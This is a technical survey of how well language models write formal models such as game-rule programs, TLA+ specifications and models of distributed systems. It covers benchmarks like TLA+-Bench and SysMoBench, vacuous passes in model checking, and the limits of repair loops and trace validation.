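The first factor, the play cost, has to be measured. Aguilar Martín treats it as the same for rare and common versions of the rule and gives some evidence for this. When he raised the move limit from 30 to 100, the share of random games that reached it fell from 44% to 7%, while the share of skilled games stayed between 18% and 28%, with no clear trend. He also proves that the play cost can't exceed the probability that, during a game, the search runs the program in a state where the program is wrong. Until that happens, two planners that use the same random numbers,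 one with the true rules and one with the faulty program, play identically.

The formula is more useful for understanding the problem than for certifying a program, since anyone who knew the rarity and cost of a missing rule would simply add the rule. Aguilar Martín's second result needs neither number. Suppose a program's errors would show up in more than a share ε of random games. The chance that N random games reveal none of them is then less than (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

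ε = ln(1/δ) / N

If a program passes N games without an error, then with confidence 1 − δ its errors affect at most a share ln(1/δ)/N of games. For N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the share is 3.0 / 2,000, or about 0.15%. Aguilar Martín states the bound for inference functions, but the same reasoning applies to transitions.

The bound holds only if the test detects every error it encounters and the program is finished before anyone draws the test games. If the language model has already repaired its code until it passed those games, a perfect score on them is expected. Drawing new games after the last repair solves this problem and takes little effort.

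The bound also covers only games played at random, as the test games were. It limits errors to 0.15% of such games, but skilled players may steer into those games every time. Extending the bound to all ways of playing means multiplying it by the number of choices per turn, once for every turn. For Leduc poker, with up to three choices at each of eight turns, the factor is 3^8 = 6,561. With the 8,000 test games that Aguilar Martín used there, the extended bound is above 100% and therefore useless.

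### Beacon

Games with hidden information need a separate test of what each player can see and infer. A transition test compares complete states, so it never calls the functions for observation and inference. Aguilar Martín demonstrated this with a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the centre square. When the rulebook did not mention the hidden square, the generated program had a transition accuracy of 100%, but its output for what a player sees was correct only 2% of the time.

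A small game called Beacon was designed to show that even a test of the inference function can fail if it uses random games. Each of two players secretly receives a type, 0 or 1, and knows only their own. Each player then takes eight turns, choosing between two actions on every turn. One action is safe and the other loses immediately. Which one is safe depends on the player's own type, so a safe move reveals that player's type. After the last turn, each player guesses the other's type, and a player who guesses right beats one who guesses wrong.

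A player who understands the rules always survives to the final round. A random player survives eight turns with probability 1/256, so two random players both reach the final round in one game out of 65,536.

Aguilar Martín wrote an inference function that is correct except in the final round, where it returns the wrong type. A test on 2,000 random games found no errors in 8,156 checks. A player using this function lost all 1,200 games against an opponent with the correct function, whereas two players with the correct function always draw.

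The 0.15% bound holds for this function. Its errors affect about 0.0015% of random games but every game between competent players.

Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with one played by a planner that had the true rules was enough to repair the test, which then found four errors in 8,190 checks. One guided game was enough because skilled play in Beacon always reaches the final round. Other games need a larger share of guided play. If each of N test games is guided with probability λ and a program passes them all, then with confidence 1 − δ its errors affect at most ln(1/δ)/(λN) of the games that the guiding planner would play. With 2,000 games, half of them guided, this bound is 0.3% at 95% confidence.

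The guiding planner should use the true rules, because a planner that relies on the faulty program might avoid the states in which the program is wrong. These experiments had a correct program available, but someone formalizing a system for the first time would not, and would have to record skilled play in the real system instead. Recorded runs of software have the same weakness as random games, because they seldom include rare failures.

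### Stating a rule and showing it

After a test showed that a program was missing a rule, giving the language model example games did not fix the program, even when the rule had decided some of those games. If the rule decided none of the games, no learner could infer the rule from them, because the correct program and the faulty one agree on every recorded step.

Aguilar Martín gave two sizes of GPT-5.4 the rulebook with the piece-count rule removed, along with up to 120 steps that demonstrated the rule. None of the resulting programs contained it. With 54 examples from real games and 12 rounds of repair, accuracy stopped at 96%. With invented positions that could not arise in play, the larger model broke previously correct parts of its program, and accuracy fell to 0.4%. When the rulebook stated the rule, the smaller model wrote it correctly on the first attempt. In 120 further runs that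 started with 40 to 200 recorded games, every program again lacked the rule.

He found that the error messages in those 120 runs were cut off before they showed the correct result, so the language models had hardly seen the evidence. He fixed the messages and repeated the experiment 12 times, but all 12 programs still lacked the rule. In nine of them, the language model had corrected everything else.

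He concludes that language models translate rules they are given but do not infer missing ones. The evidence comes almost entirely from one family of language models and one rule. Three runs with Qwen3-Coder and two with Claude Sonnet gave the same result. In one of the Claude runs, the language model examined the mismatched games and concluded that its draw at the move limit "already matched the specification". This suggests another explanation for the result, that the language model followed the rulebook, which called for a draw, over the records, which showed a win. That is a different failure from being unable to infer a rule when no text contradicts it.

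Language models can do more than translate written rules into code, since coding agents have now inferred many rules without any text. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games that come with no rules or stated goal. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), an agent writes a Python program of the game, checks it against everything observed so far and plans with it. The agent fully solved 8 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.4, from the family that Aguilar Martín tested, and 15 with GPT-5.5. In *Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), a similar system using GPT-5.6 Sol cleared 179 of the 183 levels in those games.

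Twin also collects its evidence differently, from the states that its agent's plans lead to, which random games often miss. The agent may not make a move that counts towards its score until its program reproduces every step seen so far. It then carries out its plan one move at a time and stops as soon as the game differs from the program's prediction. The mismatch goes into the record, and the agent has to repair the program before it continues. As Skoutnev and colleagues note, reproducing past steps doesn't show that the program is right about states the agent has not seen.

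A proof about a learned program can also be wrong about the real game. In *Algebraic World Model*, Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a system that clears all 183 levels and then translates the learned rules into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They made two levels impossible by setting the action budget just below the cost of the cheapest possible win, and ran the system three times on each. All six runs proved that, under the learned rules, no sequence of moves wins within the budget. Each proof also gave a minimum cost for winning. Four of these minimums were correct, but in the other two runs the real game allowed a cheaper win.

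Lean had checked all six proofs, and the mistake was in the learned rules. Pan and colleagues show that a proof about the formal model also holds for the real game if the model can reproduce every optimal win that the real game allows. The two faulty models were too narrow to do so. When the researchers told the system only that a better win existed, it revised the rules and proved the correct minimum in both cases.

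## TLA+ specifications written from English descriptions

Researchers can check a program that models a game by playing the real game. A protocol or booking system described in English often has no running implementation, so there are no recorded runs to compare the specification with. Researchers can still run a model checker on the specification the language model wrote. TLC, a model checker for TLA+, needs the specification and a short configuration file that gives values to the constants (two threads, for example) and names the properties to check.

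In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 1,614 specifications in 13 public repositories. They discarded near-duplicates, broken files and test scaffolding, and kept 1,300. Of these, 403 come with a configuration file under which TLC runs and finds no violation, while the other 897 only parse. For the evaluation, they took the 146 of the 403 that describe a system with behaviour worth checking, then removed 46 that have a single reachable state because every language model would pass those, leaving 100 tasks.

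GPT-5 wrote the English description of each task, keeping the original names of variables and definitions. People who knew TLA+ compared 100 of its descriptions with the specifications and judged 83 fully faithful and 3 unfaithful. The language model being tested sees only the description and gets one attempt.

Grading has two stages. First, the TLA+ parser, SANY, must accept the file. Then TLC runs on it with the original configuration file, and the answer counts as correct if TLC explores every reachable state without finding a violation. But the configuration file only names the properties. If it lists `MutualExclusion`, TLC checks whatever the language model defined under that name, so a definition that is too weak can still pass.

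| Language model | Parses | Correct | Correct when told the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87% | 16% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 10% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 4% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B (open-weight) | 29% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | 23% | 0% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-20b (open-weight) | 7% | 1% | 3% |

All six date from 2024 or 2025, so newer language models may do much better. With one attempt per task, the sampling error is about 4 to 7 points.

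### Failing on a name

One task is to specify a 12-hour clock. The original specification has a variable `hr`, a starting condition `HCini` (the hour is between 1 and 12), a step `HCnxt`, and a formula `HC` that combines them. One language model described the clock correctly but made the range of hours a constant, `Hrs`, which the configuration doesn't assign a value. It also named the combined formula `Spec` instead of `HC`. TLC stopped before exploring any states, and the answer was counted as wrong.

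The clock was hardly a fair test. The description that Bisharat and colleagues print for it never mentions `HC`, and their prompt tells every language model to include a formula called `Spec`. A model that followed the instructions could pass only by also guessing the name `HC` or remembering it from the original specification, a well-known teaching example.

Mismatches of this kind dominate the results. The table below covers the 300 answers from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

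| Outcome | Meaning | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | TLC finds no violation | 30 |
| Configuration mismatch | Names or constants differ from those in the configuration | 174 |
| Parse failure | The file is not valid TLA+ | 61 |
| Malformed temporal formula | A formula about behaviour over time is ill-formed | 21 |
| Deadlock | TLC reaches a state with no next step | 6 |
| Safety violation | An invariant fails | 3 |
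| Resource limit | TLC runs out of time or memory | 3 |
| Run-time error | TLC cannot evaluate an expression in some state | 2 |
| Liveness violation | A liveness property fails | 0 |

The model checker TLC got as far as searching the states of only 44 answers, and 30 of those passed. It found a violated property in just three of the 270 failures. The other failures are much better evidence of how well the language models handled syntax and naming than of whether they understood the systems.

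The same problem affects the results by difficulty. Bisharat and colleagues sorted the tasks into three tiers. Basic tasks have a single process and simple data, intermediate tasks have several processes or modules and more demanding invariants, and advanced tasks use temporal properties, fairness or unbounded structures. The three language models were correct on 25% of basic tasks and 2% of tasks in each harder tier. But the share of answers with a configuration mismatch also rose, from 50% to 57% to 68%, perhaps because longer specifications have more names to get wrong. Some of the drop in correctness may therefore come from these mismatches rather than from modelling errors.

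*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same group, shows how much the set-up matters. It gave GPT-5 three worked examples before each of 26 tasks. All 26 answers parsed and 7 (27%) passed TLC, compared with 4% in TLA+-Bench. The tasks, descriptions and prompts all differed, so the two figures can't show whether GPT-5 is good at writing TLA+ specifications. The study also tested 25 open-weight language models with four prompt styles, and no answer passed TLC under three of them. The researchers attribute nearly all of those failures to problems in the test environment, such as modules that TLC could not find, so these results are not evidence of the models' ability.

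### The correctness envelope

TLA+-Bench's main contribution is to report four success rates side by side. The paper calls the range between them the correctness envelope. Each rate pools results from the three stronger language models.

| What counts as correct | Answers out of 300 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Passes TLC, with the names supplied in the prompt | 56 | 18.7% |
| Passes TLC, without the names | 30 | 10.0% |
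| Also changes state and checks some behaviour | 12 | 4.0% |
| Also has a property that survives a mutation test | 5 | 1.7% |

For the first row, the language models wrote new answers after seeing the names of the constants and properties. Passes rose by only 26, although 174 of the original answers had failed because they did not match the configuration. Presumably many of those answers had other faults too, or their replacements still did not match.

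The last two rows show the results of regrading the original 30 passes to find vacuous ones. A single wrong symbol can cause a vacuous pass, as in the specification below, which is meant to sell one seat to Ann or Bob. In TLA+, `buyers'` is the value of `buyers` after the step, and `#` means "is not equal to".

```
Init     == buyers = {}
Book(c)  == IF buyers # {} THEN buyers' = buyers \union {c}
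                           ELSE buyers' = buyers
Next     == \E c \in {"Ann", "Bob"} : Book(c)
OneBuyer == Cardinality(buyers) <= 1
```

The `#` should be `=`. As written, a customer can get the seat only if somebody has already bought it, when the condition should be that nobody has. At the start nobody has, so every attempt leaves the state unchanged. TLC finds one reachable state and confirms that the seat never has two buyers. It would also confirm any other invariant that is true at the start, including "nobody ever buys the seat". The deadlock check doesn't catch the error, because a step that changes nothing still counts as a step. With `=` in place of `#`, TLC finds three states, including ones where the seat has been sold, and the invariant holds in all of them.

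Nine of the 30 answers that passed were stuck in their starting state like this. Another nine checked only a type invariant, such as "`buyers` is always a set of customers", which restricts the kind of value a variable can hold but doesn't rule out any wrong sales. Removing both groups leaves 12 answers, or 4.0%.

For the mutation test, Bisharat and colleagues replace each invariant with `TRUE` and run TLC again. They conclude that the invariant had no effect if the run still passes, and count it as meaningful if the run fails. The stuck seat specification still passes with `OneBuyer == TRUE`, so the test correctly flags it.

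The corrected specification also passes again, because no state can violate `TRUE`, so the test flags a good invariant as vacuous. The second run can fail only if the specification uses the same definition somewhere else. The clock does this, since `HCini` is both its invariant and its starting condition. Replacing `HCini` with `TRUE` leaves the hour without a starting value, and TLC stops with an error. The test therefore doesn't flag the clock's invariant, even though it only says that the hour is between 1 and 12. Twelve of the 30 passes had only temporal properties, to which the test does not apply. The researchers counted all twelve as failures and therefore call 1.7% a conservative lower bound, but the problem with `TRUE` is more basic. The 4.0% is the better estimate of the share of answers that checked something real.

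A more useful mutation makes the property too strong. Changing `<= 1` to `<= 0` in the seat example amounts to Lamport's test for a formal model that does nothing. The corrected specification violates the new property after one step, while the stuck version still passes. AI4FM, which also produced TLA+-Bench, uses a similar test to grade *TLA-Prover*, a language model trained with TLC's verdicts as its reward. The highest grade requires TLC to detect a violation after the property is deliberately altered. TLA-Prover earned that grade on 30% of its test problems, the same share that passed TLC at all.

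A user can also put a deliberate bug in an action. If `Book` adds every customer without checking whether the seat is taken, Ann and Bob both get the seat and `OneBuyer` fails. This proves that the invariant can catch at least one bug, but not that the original specification ever leaves its initial state, so a careful user would want both kinds of test.

Vacuous passes are an old problem in hardware design. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) cites work by Beer and colleagues at IBM, who found that typically 20% of the formulas in a first verification run were trivially valid. In their experience, trivial validity always pointed to a real mistake in the design, the specification or the assumed environment.

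Some weak properties would also get past the 4.0% screen. In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, a newsletter post from March 2026, Wayne, who teaches TLA+, examined specifications that beginners had produced with AI. In one of them, an action sets `gadgetDetected` to true and `decision` to "block" in the same step. The property then requires that whenever a gadget has been detected, the decision is "block". The property isn't a tautology, and the state does change, but it mostly repeats what the action already says. Wayne calls such properties obvious because they fail if someone forgets a condition or a variable. He says the valuable properties are subtle ones, which fail because of concurrency or bad behaviour several steps earlier. He sees the obvious kind in almost every AI-written specification. He and a client also could not get Claude to write a good liveness property, even with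 explicit instructions. An expert in distributed systems did get a much more demanding property from a language model, so part of the problem may be that some users don't know what to ask for.

### Properties supplied by the user

One remedy is to take the properties out of the language model's hands. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PAT-Agent*, had users state each requirement in English along with the expected result, valid or invalid. The tool writes formal models for PAT, a model checker with its own language for concurrent processes, and works in four stages:

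- **Plan.** OpenAI's o3-mini reads the description, lists the constants, variables and actions with their conditions, and writes a line-by-line plan in English.
- **Generate.** Claude 3.7 Sonnet turns the plan into code, with the help of notes on syntax and the most similar earlier example.
- **Check.** PAT checks every property and compares the result with what the user expected.
- **Repair.** If a result differs, Claude receives the counterexample and advice on what to change, for up to five rounds.

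One of the systems is a car with an owner, a key, a door and an engine. In the first version, the owner could get in, start the engine and get out, after which the car drove off by itself. In the repair prompt, the most suspect actions are those that come late in the counterexample or occur often in it, which here meant `start_driving`. The prompt recommends a stricter condition for a safety violation, such as requiring the owner to be in the car, and a looser one for a liveness violation.

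Zuo and colleagues tested the tool on 40 systems with 133 properties in total, taken from PAT's own library, a collection of exercises and a textbook. After repair, all 40 formal models gave the expected result on every property. That number fell to 30 without the repair loop, 24 without the plan, and 19 without either. The plan helped most with syntax. Every formal model written from a plan compiled on the first attempt, compared with three quarters of those written without one. Repair raised the number of fully passing systems slowly, from 30 to 31 after one round, to 35 after two, and to 40 only by the fifth.

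The 100% score is limited evidence of success for two reasons. The researchers say they tailored the repair advice to violations they had seen in these same datasets, so the score may not carry over to new systems. The loop also stops as soon as the results match, so any formal model that leaves it early is guaranteed to have passed, as with the repaired game code.

The car example shows how a specification can pass and still be wrong. The paper gives three of the car's requirements: the system never deadlocks, the key never gets locked inside, and the car never drives without its owner. Suppose the repair made the condition on `start_driving` too strict ever to hold. The owner could still open the door and start the engine, so the system would not deadlock, and the car would meet all three requirements without ever moving. Advice to tighten conditions after every safety violation makes this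 kind of error more likely.

PAT can check whether a state is reachable, so it can catch this if the user thinks to add a requirement such as "the car can drive", with an expected result of valid. One such requirement for each important action would rule out the most obvious vacuous passes. Keeping some properties out of the loop and checking them only at the end would be a stronger safeguard.

Zuo and colleagues came closest to this in a study with 20 people, most of whom had never used PAT. Half used PAT-Agent and half used any other resource they liked, including language models. All modelled the same four systems, and the researchers scored the results against their own reference properties.

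| Average over four systems | PAT-Agent | Other resources |
|---|---|---|
| Time per system | 12.9 minutes | 17.1 minutes |
| Properties written correctly | 99.6% | 75.0% |
| Reference properties with the expected result | 96.9% | 66.3% |

These differences are large for such a small group, and the reference properties did not come from the participants. But everyone began with a clear description of each system and its requirements, so the study measured how well people formalize requirements that someone else has chosen. It did not test whether a user would notice that nothing in the list requires the car to drive.

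Newcomb and Ochoa found some form of repair loop in 12 of the 34 papers they reviewed, and note that several studies check whether the output compiles but largely skip its meaning. They don't report how often researchers correct a generated model by hand before checking it, but they describe one clear case among seven papers that generate formal models for model checking. In that study, GPT-4 translated diagrams into a language for concurrent systems, none of its first attempts compiled, and the researchers fixed them manually before running the model checker. Newcomb and Ochoa also write that many researchers judge correctness by reading the generated models themselves, which limits how many they can examine and makes the results partly subjective.

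Test cases can check a specification independently of its properties. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM generated Test Cases* (2026) evaluates how well language models can use the requirements to write examples of situations that a specification should allow or forbid. For a specification of seat sales, "Ann buys the seat" should be possible and "Ann and Bob both buy the seat" should not. A specification that gets stuck before anyone can buy the seat would fail the first test. Because the tests and the specification come from the same English text, a requirement missing from the text will probably be missing from both. If the system already exists as code, recordings of its runs can fill some of those gaps.

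## Models of distributed systems written from source code

Researchers can run a system that already exists as code, record what it does and check whether a formal model allows the same behaviour.

A language model can read one system's code and write a formal model of another. The SysMoBench team asked Claude for a TLA+ specification of the Raft code in etcd, a distributed key-value store. Raft is a protocol that lets several servers keep identical copies of a log even if some of them fail. The servers elect a leader by majority vote for each numbered term, and the leader adds entries to the log and commits an entry once a majority has stored it. Claude's specification parsed and ran in TLC, the TLA+ model checker, but it was essentially the one from the appendix of the Raft paper and had little to do with etcd's code. SIGOPS, the operating systems group of the Association for Computing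 Machinery, published the team's account in May 2026.

### Eleven systems and four measures

SysMoBench, the benchmark that supplied the spinlock example, covers eleven systems. Four are small components of the Asterinas operating system. The other seven are distributed: the Raft implementations for etcd and Redis, ZooKeeper's leader election, the replication protocol of Xline, and three programs generated by a compiler called PGo. Their source code ranges from 175 to 5,360 lines.

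Cheng and colleagues make many of the abstraction choices themselves. Their prompt for etcd lists the message types, the four states a server can be in and rules such as one vote per term. They also tell the language model to leave out snapshots and configuration changes. The benchmark therefore tests whether a language model can accurately describe a chosen set of behaviours, and provides less evidence about whether it could choose them.

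Three kinds of agent attempt each system:

- The basic modelling agent gives a language model the source code and the list of requirements.
- The code translation agent translates the code into TLA+ statement by statement, then assembles the pieces using the program's control flow.
- The trace learning agent sees only recorded runs and has to infer the formal model from them.

Each agent makes five attempts, with up to three rounds of error messages, and the best formal model counts. Four measures then grade it:

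| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Syntax | 100% if the whole file parses; otherwise half of (actions that parse on their own ÷ all actions) |
| Runtime | actions that TLC reaches and runs without error ÷ all actions in the formal model |
| Conformance | logged actions of the code that replay without a mismatch ÷ all logged actions of the code |
| Invariants | properties that hold ÷ all properties on the benchmark's list |

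A file must parse completely before TLC runs it, and it must run before the benchmark measures conformance and invariants. The invariant measure also covers liveness properties. People wrote the properties as templates, and a language model fills in the variable names from each generated file.

### Replaying recorded runs

Conformance checks originally relied on trace validation. Researchers add logging statements to the real code so that each run records a trace of actions and variable values. TLC then searches the formal model for a path that matches the trace. A spinlock trace might record that thread 1 takes the lock, thread 2 tries to take it and fails, and thread 1 releases it. If the formal model's Unlock action leaves the lock taken, TLC finds no match for the release.

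The names in a generated formal model often differ from those in the log, so Cheng and colleagues have another language model match them. They tested this step by making ten variants of correct formal models of the spinlock and etcd's Raft, with different names and levels of detail. The correct models kept their perfect scores. This is good evidence that the matching doesn't lower the scores of correct models, but it doesn't show that faulty models always score lower.

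Replaying a whole trace gives little information about what went wrong. Cheng and colleagues note in their Specula paper that TLC reports only how far it got, and that the actual error may lie many steps earlier. Steps after the mismatch also go untested.

The team's later method, transition validation, cuts each trace into windows, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. For each window separately, TLC checks whether the formal model's action can lead from the recorded state to the recorded next state. An error in one window no longer prevents TLC from checking the others, and every action gets its own pass rate.

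This check can still miss a formal model that allows too much. In *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, Dubray (2026) wrote a deliberately loose specification of a lock, in which acquiring the lock could make any thread its holder. The specification passed all 28 recorded windows when the recorded next state only had to be possible, but just 11 when it had to be the only possible next state. The stricter test suits the spinlock recordings, which are deterministic, but it would wrongly reject a correct formal model of a system where the same action can have several outcomes.

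### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The first results cover four language models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. All four scored 80% or 100% for conformance on the spinlock. Only Claude's formal models of etcd's Raft reached the conformance test. The table shows Claude's scores on three systems, including a small distributed queue generated by PGo.

| System | Agent | Syntax | Runtime | Conformance | Invariants |
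|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinlock | Basic modelling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spinlock | Code translation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| etcd's Raft | Basic modelling | 100% | 25.00% | 7.69% | 69.23% |
| etcd's Raft | Code translation | 100% | 66.67% | 15.38% | 92.31% |
| Queue | Basic modelling | 100% | 33.33% | 33.33% | 0% |
| Queue | Code translation | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The two conformance scores for etcd are what one and two correct actions out of 13 would give, but the translated formal model satisfied 92% of the properties. The translated queue shows this mismatch more clearly, with full scores on every measure except agreement with the real queue. The other three language models' translations of the queue got the same four scores.

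The trace learning agent produced no formal model that passed the runtime check for any system. Recorded runs show what happened but not the conditions under which it could happen, and etcd's traces were also too long for most of the language models' context windows.

Formal models written with the basic modelling agent violated 8.3% of the safety properties and 41.9% of the liveness properties. Most liveness failures for the spinlock came from fairness assumptions. A typical mistake was to assume weak fairness for the system as a whole. This requires only that some step keeps happening, so it permits the spinlock's endless loop.

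For etcd's Raft, the liveness failures came from errors in the actions themselves, including conflicting updates. The paper prints a formal model that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote by translation, and its action for handling a vote request contains such a conflict. In simplified form, the action requires both of these lines to be true:

```
/\ messages' = messages \union {reply}
/\ messages' = messages \ {request}
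```

Here `messages'` is the set of messages in transit after the step. The top line keeps the request in that set and the bottom line removes it. No set satisfies both, so the step can never happen. Servers never answer a vote request, so none becomes leader. The property "no term has two leaders" then holds vacuously, while the property "the servers eventually elect a leader" fails.

Imperfect formal models were still useful for finding bugs. Agents working from older versions of the code, without hints about particular bugs, wrote formal models that reproduced five known bugs. One was in Asterinas's mutex, where a failed attempt to take the lock released it.

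The SIGOPS article reports a rerun with eleven newer language models. Nearly all scored close to 100% on syntax, and runtime scores ranged from 30% to 92%. The average score was about 46% on conformance and about 41% on invariants. On invariants, the weakest language model scored 16% and Gemini 3.1 scored 81%.

These averages cover all eleven systems, including easy ones that raise the scores, so they don't show that conformance on etcd tripled from 15%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well on the Asterinas locks but scored only 25% overall on both Redis's Raft and Xline. On the complex distributed systems, the formal models that ran scored between 10% and 50% on conformance and invariants. The low averages are for language models used without a specialised agent. The team's own agent, Specula, scores 100% on both measures.

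### Two errors in ZooKeeper

Claude Sonnet's formal model of ZooKeeper's leader election contains two errors that the SIGOPS article examines in detail. During an election, ZooKeeper's servers send each other votes and may change their minds. Each server keeps a table with one entry per sender, so a new vote from the same sender overwrites the old one. Sonnet wrote this instead:

```
recvVotes' = recvVotes \union {newVote}
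```

This line adds the new vote but keeps the old one. Suppose there are five servers, so a candidate needs three votes, and server 2 votes for server 1 and then switches to server 5. The real table then counts only server 2's vote for server 5. The formal model keeps both votes, so a later count could give server 1 a majority when only two servers still support it.

The other error concerns election rounds. Each server has a clock that shows its current round, and every message carries the sender's round. When a message arrives from a later round, the real server moves its clock forward and then processes the message. Sonnet's action instead had the guard `m.electionEpoch <= logicalClock[s]`, which lets the server handle a message only if the message's round is no later than the server's own. A server in round 1 could never handle a message from round 2, although the real code does this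 in every election.

Two transition windows are enough to expose both errors:

| Recorded state | Message | Next state in ZooKeeper | Next state in the formal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server 2 votes for 1 | Server 2 votes for 5 | Server 2 votes for 5 | Server 2 votes for both 1 and 5 |
| Clock at round 1 | Vote from round 2 | Clock at round 2, vote processed | None: the action is disabled |

### Reciting the textbook

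The SysMoBench team attributes this to language models reproducing textbook protocols. Adding every vote to a growing set is common in formal methods textbooks, and published TLA+ examples are probably in the training data. A language model may therefore describe the Raft protocol correctly without capturing how etcd divides each action into steps. Cheng and colleagues also observed that language models sometimes imitated classic TLA+ specifications and missed details of the system being modeled.

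This fits the ZooKeeper errors well, but recall can't explain every failure. The basic modelling agent also did poorly on code generated by PGo, where many variable names are meaningless and give few clues to the protocol. Language models have trouble even with ordinary functions that involve no protocol.

*Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight language models from 2024 and 2025 on Model-Bench, a set of 400 short Python programs from three coding benchmarks. The models had to translate each program into TLA+, including any assertions in the code. They made three attempts per program and could correct errors that TLC reported.

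If c of n attempts pass TLC, the benchmark estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts passes as

Runnable@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With n = 3, Runnable@1 is the share of attempts that pass, and Runnable@3 is the share of programs with at least one pass.

A further measure, state similarity, is the share of a reference formal model's states that also occur in the generated one. GPT-4o drafted the references, and three programmers spent two months checking and correcting them. DeepSeek-V3 did best on the original programs:

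| What DeepSeek-V3 received | Runnable@1 | Runnable@3 | State similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 37.92% | 61.00% | 4.38% |
| Python code and two worked examples | 51.75% | 66.25% | 49.55% |
| Code rewritten as a state machine and two worked examples | 43.50% | 56.00% | 68.54% |

Without examples, DeepSeek-V3 produced a formal model that passed TLC for 61% of the programs, but the passing models shared only about 4% of the reference states. They may have reached the right answers by different steps, for instance by computing in one step what the program computes in a loop. The rewritten code, which consists of numbered blocks that correspond closely to TLA+ actions, led to fewer passes but a closer match to the reference states. This is similar to the code translation agent's advantage on etcd.

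The similarity figures are approximate. Chen and colleagues' formula counts an extra bookkeeping variable as a mismatch, but their example of the formula doesn't.

Many failures came from differences between Python and TLA+. Python numbers list items from 0 and TLA+ from 1, so copying `dp[0]` unchanged stops TLC with an error. Other formal models used a sorting function that TLA+ lacks. Programs with more deeply nested loops, more branches and more variables were harder to translate. The difficulty of the original coding problem was a less reliable predictor of how hard a program was to translate.

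### Gaps in the recordings

SysMoBench lists three limits of its method. The most basic is that transition validation can't test code that didn't run during recording. In one run, the action for `upread`, an operation on one of the Asterinas locks, had no windows. Dubray's recordings of the spinlock also never show a thread spinning, because the log records a blocking acquisition only once it succeeds.

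A recorded state also leaves out detail. The team summarises a server's log by its length and the term of its last entry, but Raft sometimes has to compare the term of an entry in the middle. The team loosens checks that depend on missing detail by hand and has no systematic rule for doing so.

Someone has to build the logging, property templates and validation code for each new system. Adding etcd's Raft took one researcher four days, much less than the months an expert needs to write a formal model, but the work still requires a person who understands the system.

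A March 2026 review on the blog muratbuffalo adds that conformance may reward line-by-line translation over good abstraction. A formal model that merges several steps of the code can suit its purpose and still fail to match a detailed log. Cheng and colleagues reduce this problem by fixing the required level of detail in advance and inferring events that the log omits, but the benchmark therefore gives no credit for a simpler abstraction than the one they chose. The review also notes that five of the seven distributed systems are variations on consensus or leader election.

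Recordings can be misleading even when they cover the right code. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) examines the payment software of a working restaurant. The recordings came from the real code connected to an emulator, a program that imitates the payment terminal and processor. One request to the processor's test service showed that real replies have a different structure, which makes a series of recovery steps unreachable. The code and the emulator were based on the same misreading of the reply structure, so no recording made with the emulator could have revealed the error.

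### Newer Claude models on the same systems

Dubray's study of the spinlock and etcd's Raft had four Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5) write specifications in JavaScript, so their scores aren't comparable with the SysMoBench rerun. On the spinlock, Dubray first required a programming pattern he had designed. All four specifications passed the checks on syntax, exploration and invariants, but Opus's passed only 25 of the 28 windows, Fable's and Sonnet's 14 each, and Haiku's 6.

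Haiku's specification never left its starting state, and it passed only the six windows in which nothing changes. Fable's specification failed every window in which a thread releases the lock. Dubray calls this a defect, but the specification does release the lock when it runs from the start. Its release action also checks a bookkeeping variable that the recordings don't contain, and the test sets only the recorded variables before each window. The failure therefore reflects the test's incomplete starting states as much as any misunderstanding of locks. When Dubray instead asked for a plain function from one recorded state to the next, all 20 specifications from the four language models passed every check.

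Raft was harder. Dubray used the logging already built into etcd's Raft code to record 97 windows from five scripted runs with three servers, and asked each language model for five plain functions. None of the 20 passed every check on the first attempt. Each model was then shown its failures and rewrote its specification once.

| Language model | Windows passed out of 97 | Specifications with no invariant violation | Passing everything after one repair |
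|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 49–93 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 83–95 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 83–93 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fable 5 | 95–97 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Most of the failed windows involved votes. In one, a server that had voted for itself in term 2 received a request from an up-to-date candidate in term 3. The real server moved to term 3 and voted for the candidate, but a faulty specification also moved to term 3 and refused the vote. Raft normally compares both the term and the position of the last log entry, but the recorded state lacks that entry's term. Dubray sees the errors as another case of textbook recall, because a correct specification had to depart from the familiar rule and compare only positions. The missing information probably also made the task harder.

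Four of Fable's five specifications matched every window but broke the rule that a server can't commit entries it doesn't have. Fable had omitted a limit on the commit position and wrote in a comment that the limit was unnecessary because a proper Raft leader never sends a position beyond the follower's log. This is true of the protocol, but the exploration also tried messages that no proper leader would send, and etcd's code guards against them. None of the recorded runs contained such a message, so only exploration could find the omission.

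Repair sometimes made a specification worse overall. In three of five cases, Sonnet's rewrite fixed the failing windows it had been shown but broke many that had worked before. One specification fell from 95 correct windows to 59. A repair loop that rechecked only the earlier failures would have recorded this rewrite as a success.

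## Coding agents that test and repair their own formal models

Dubray's language models had only one chance to repair their specifications. In Specula, a tool from the group that built SysMoBench, coding agents keep testing and repairing a formal model until it matches the code. The agents then search the model for violations and try to trigger each one in the running system. Cheng and colleagues published the tool in July 2026 after running it on 48 open-source projects. Specula uses Claude Opus 4.8 by default.

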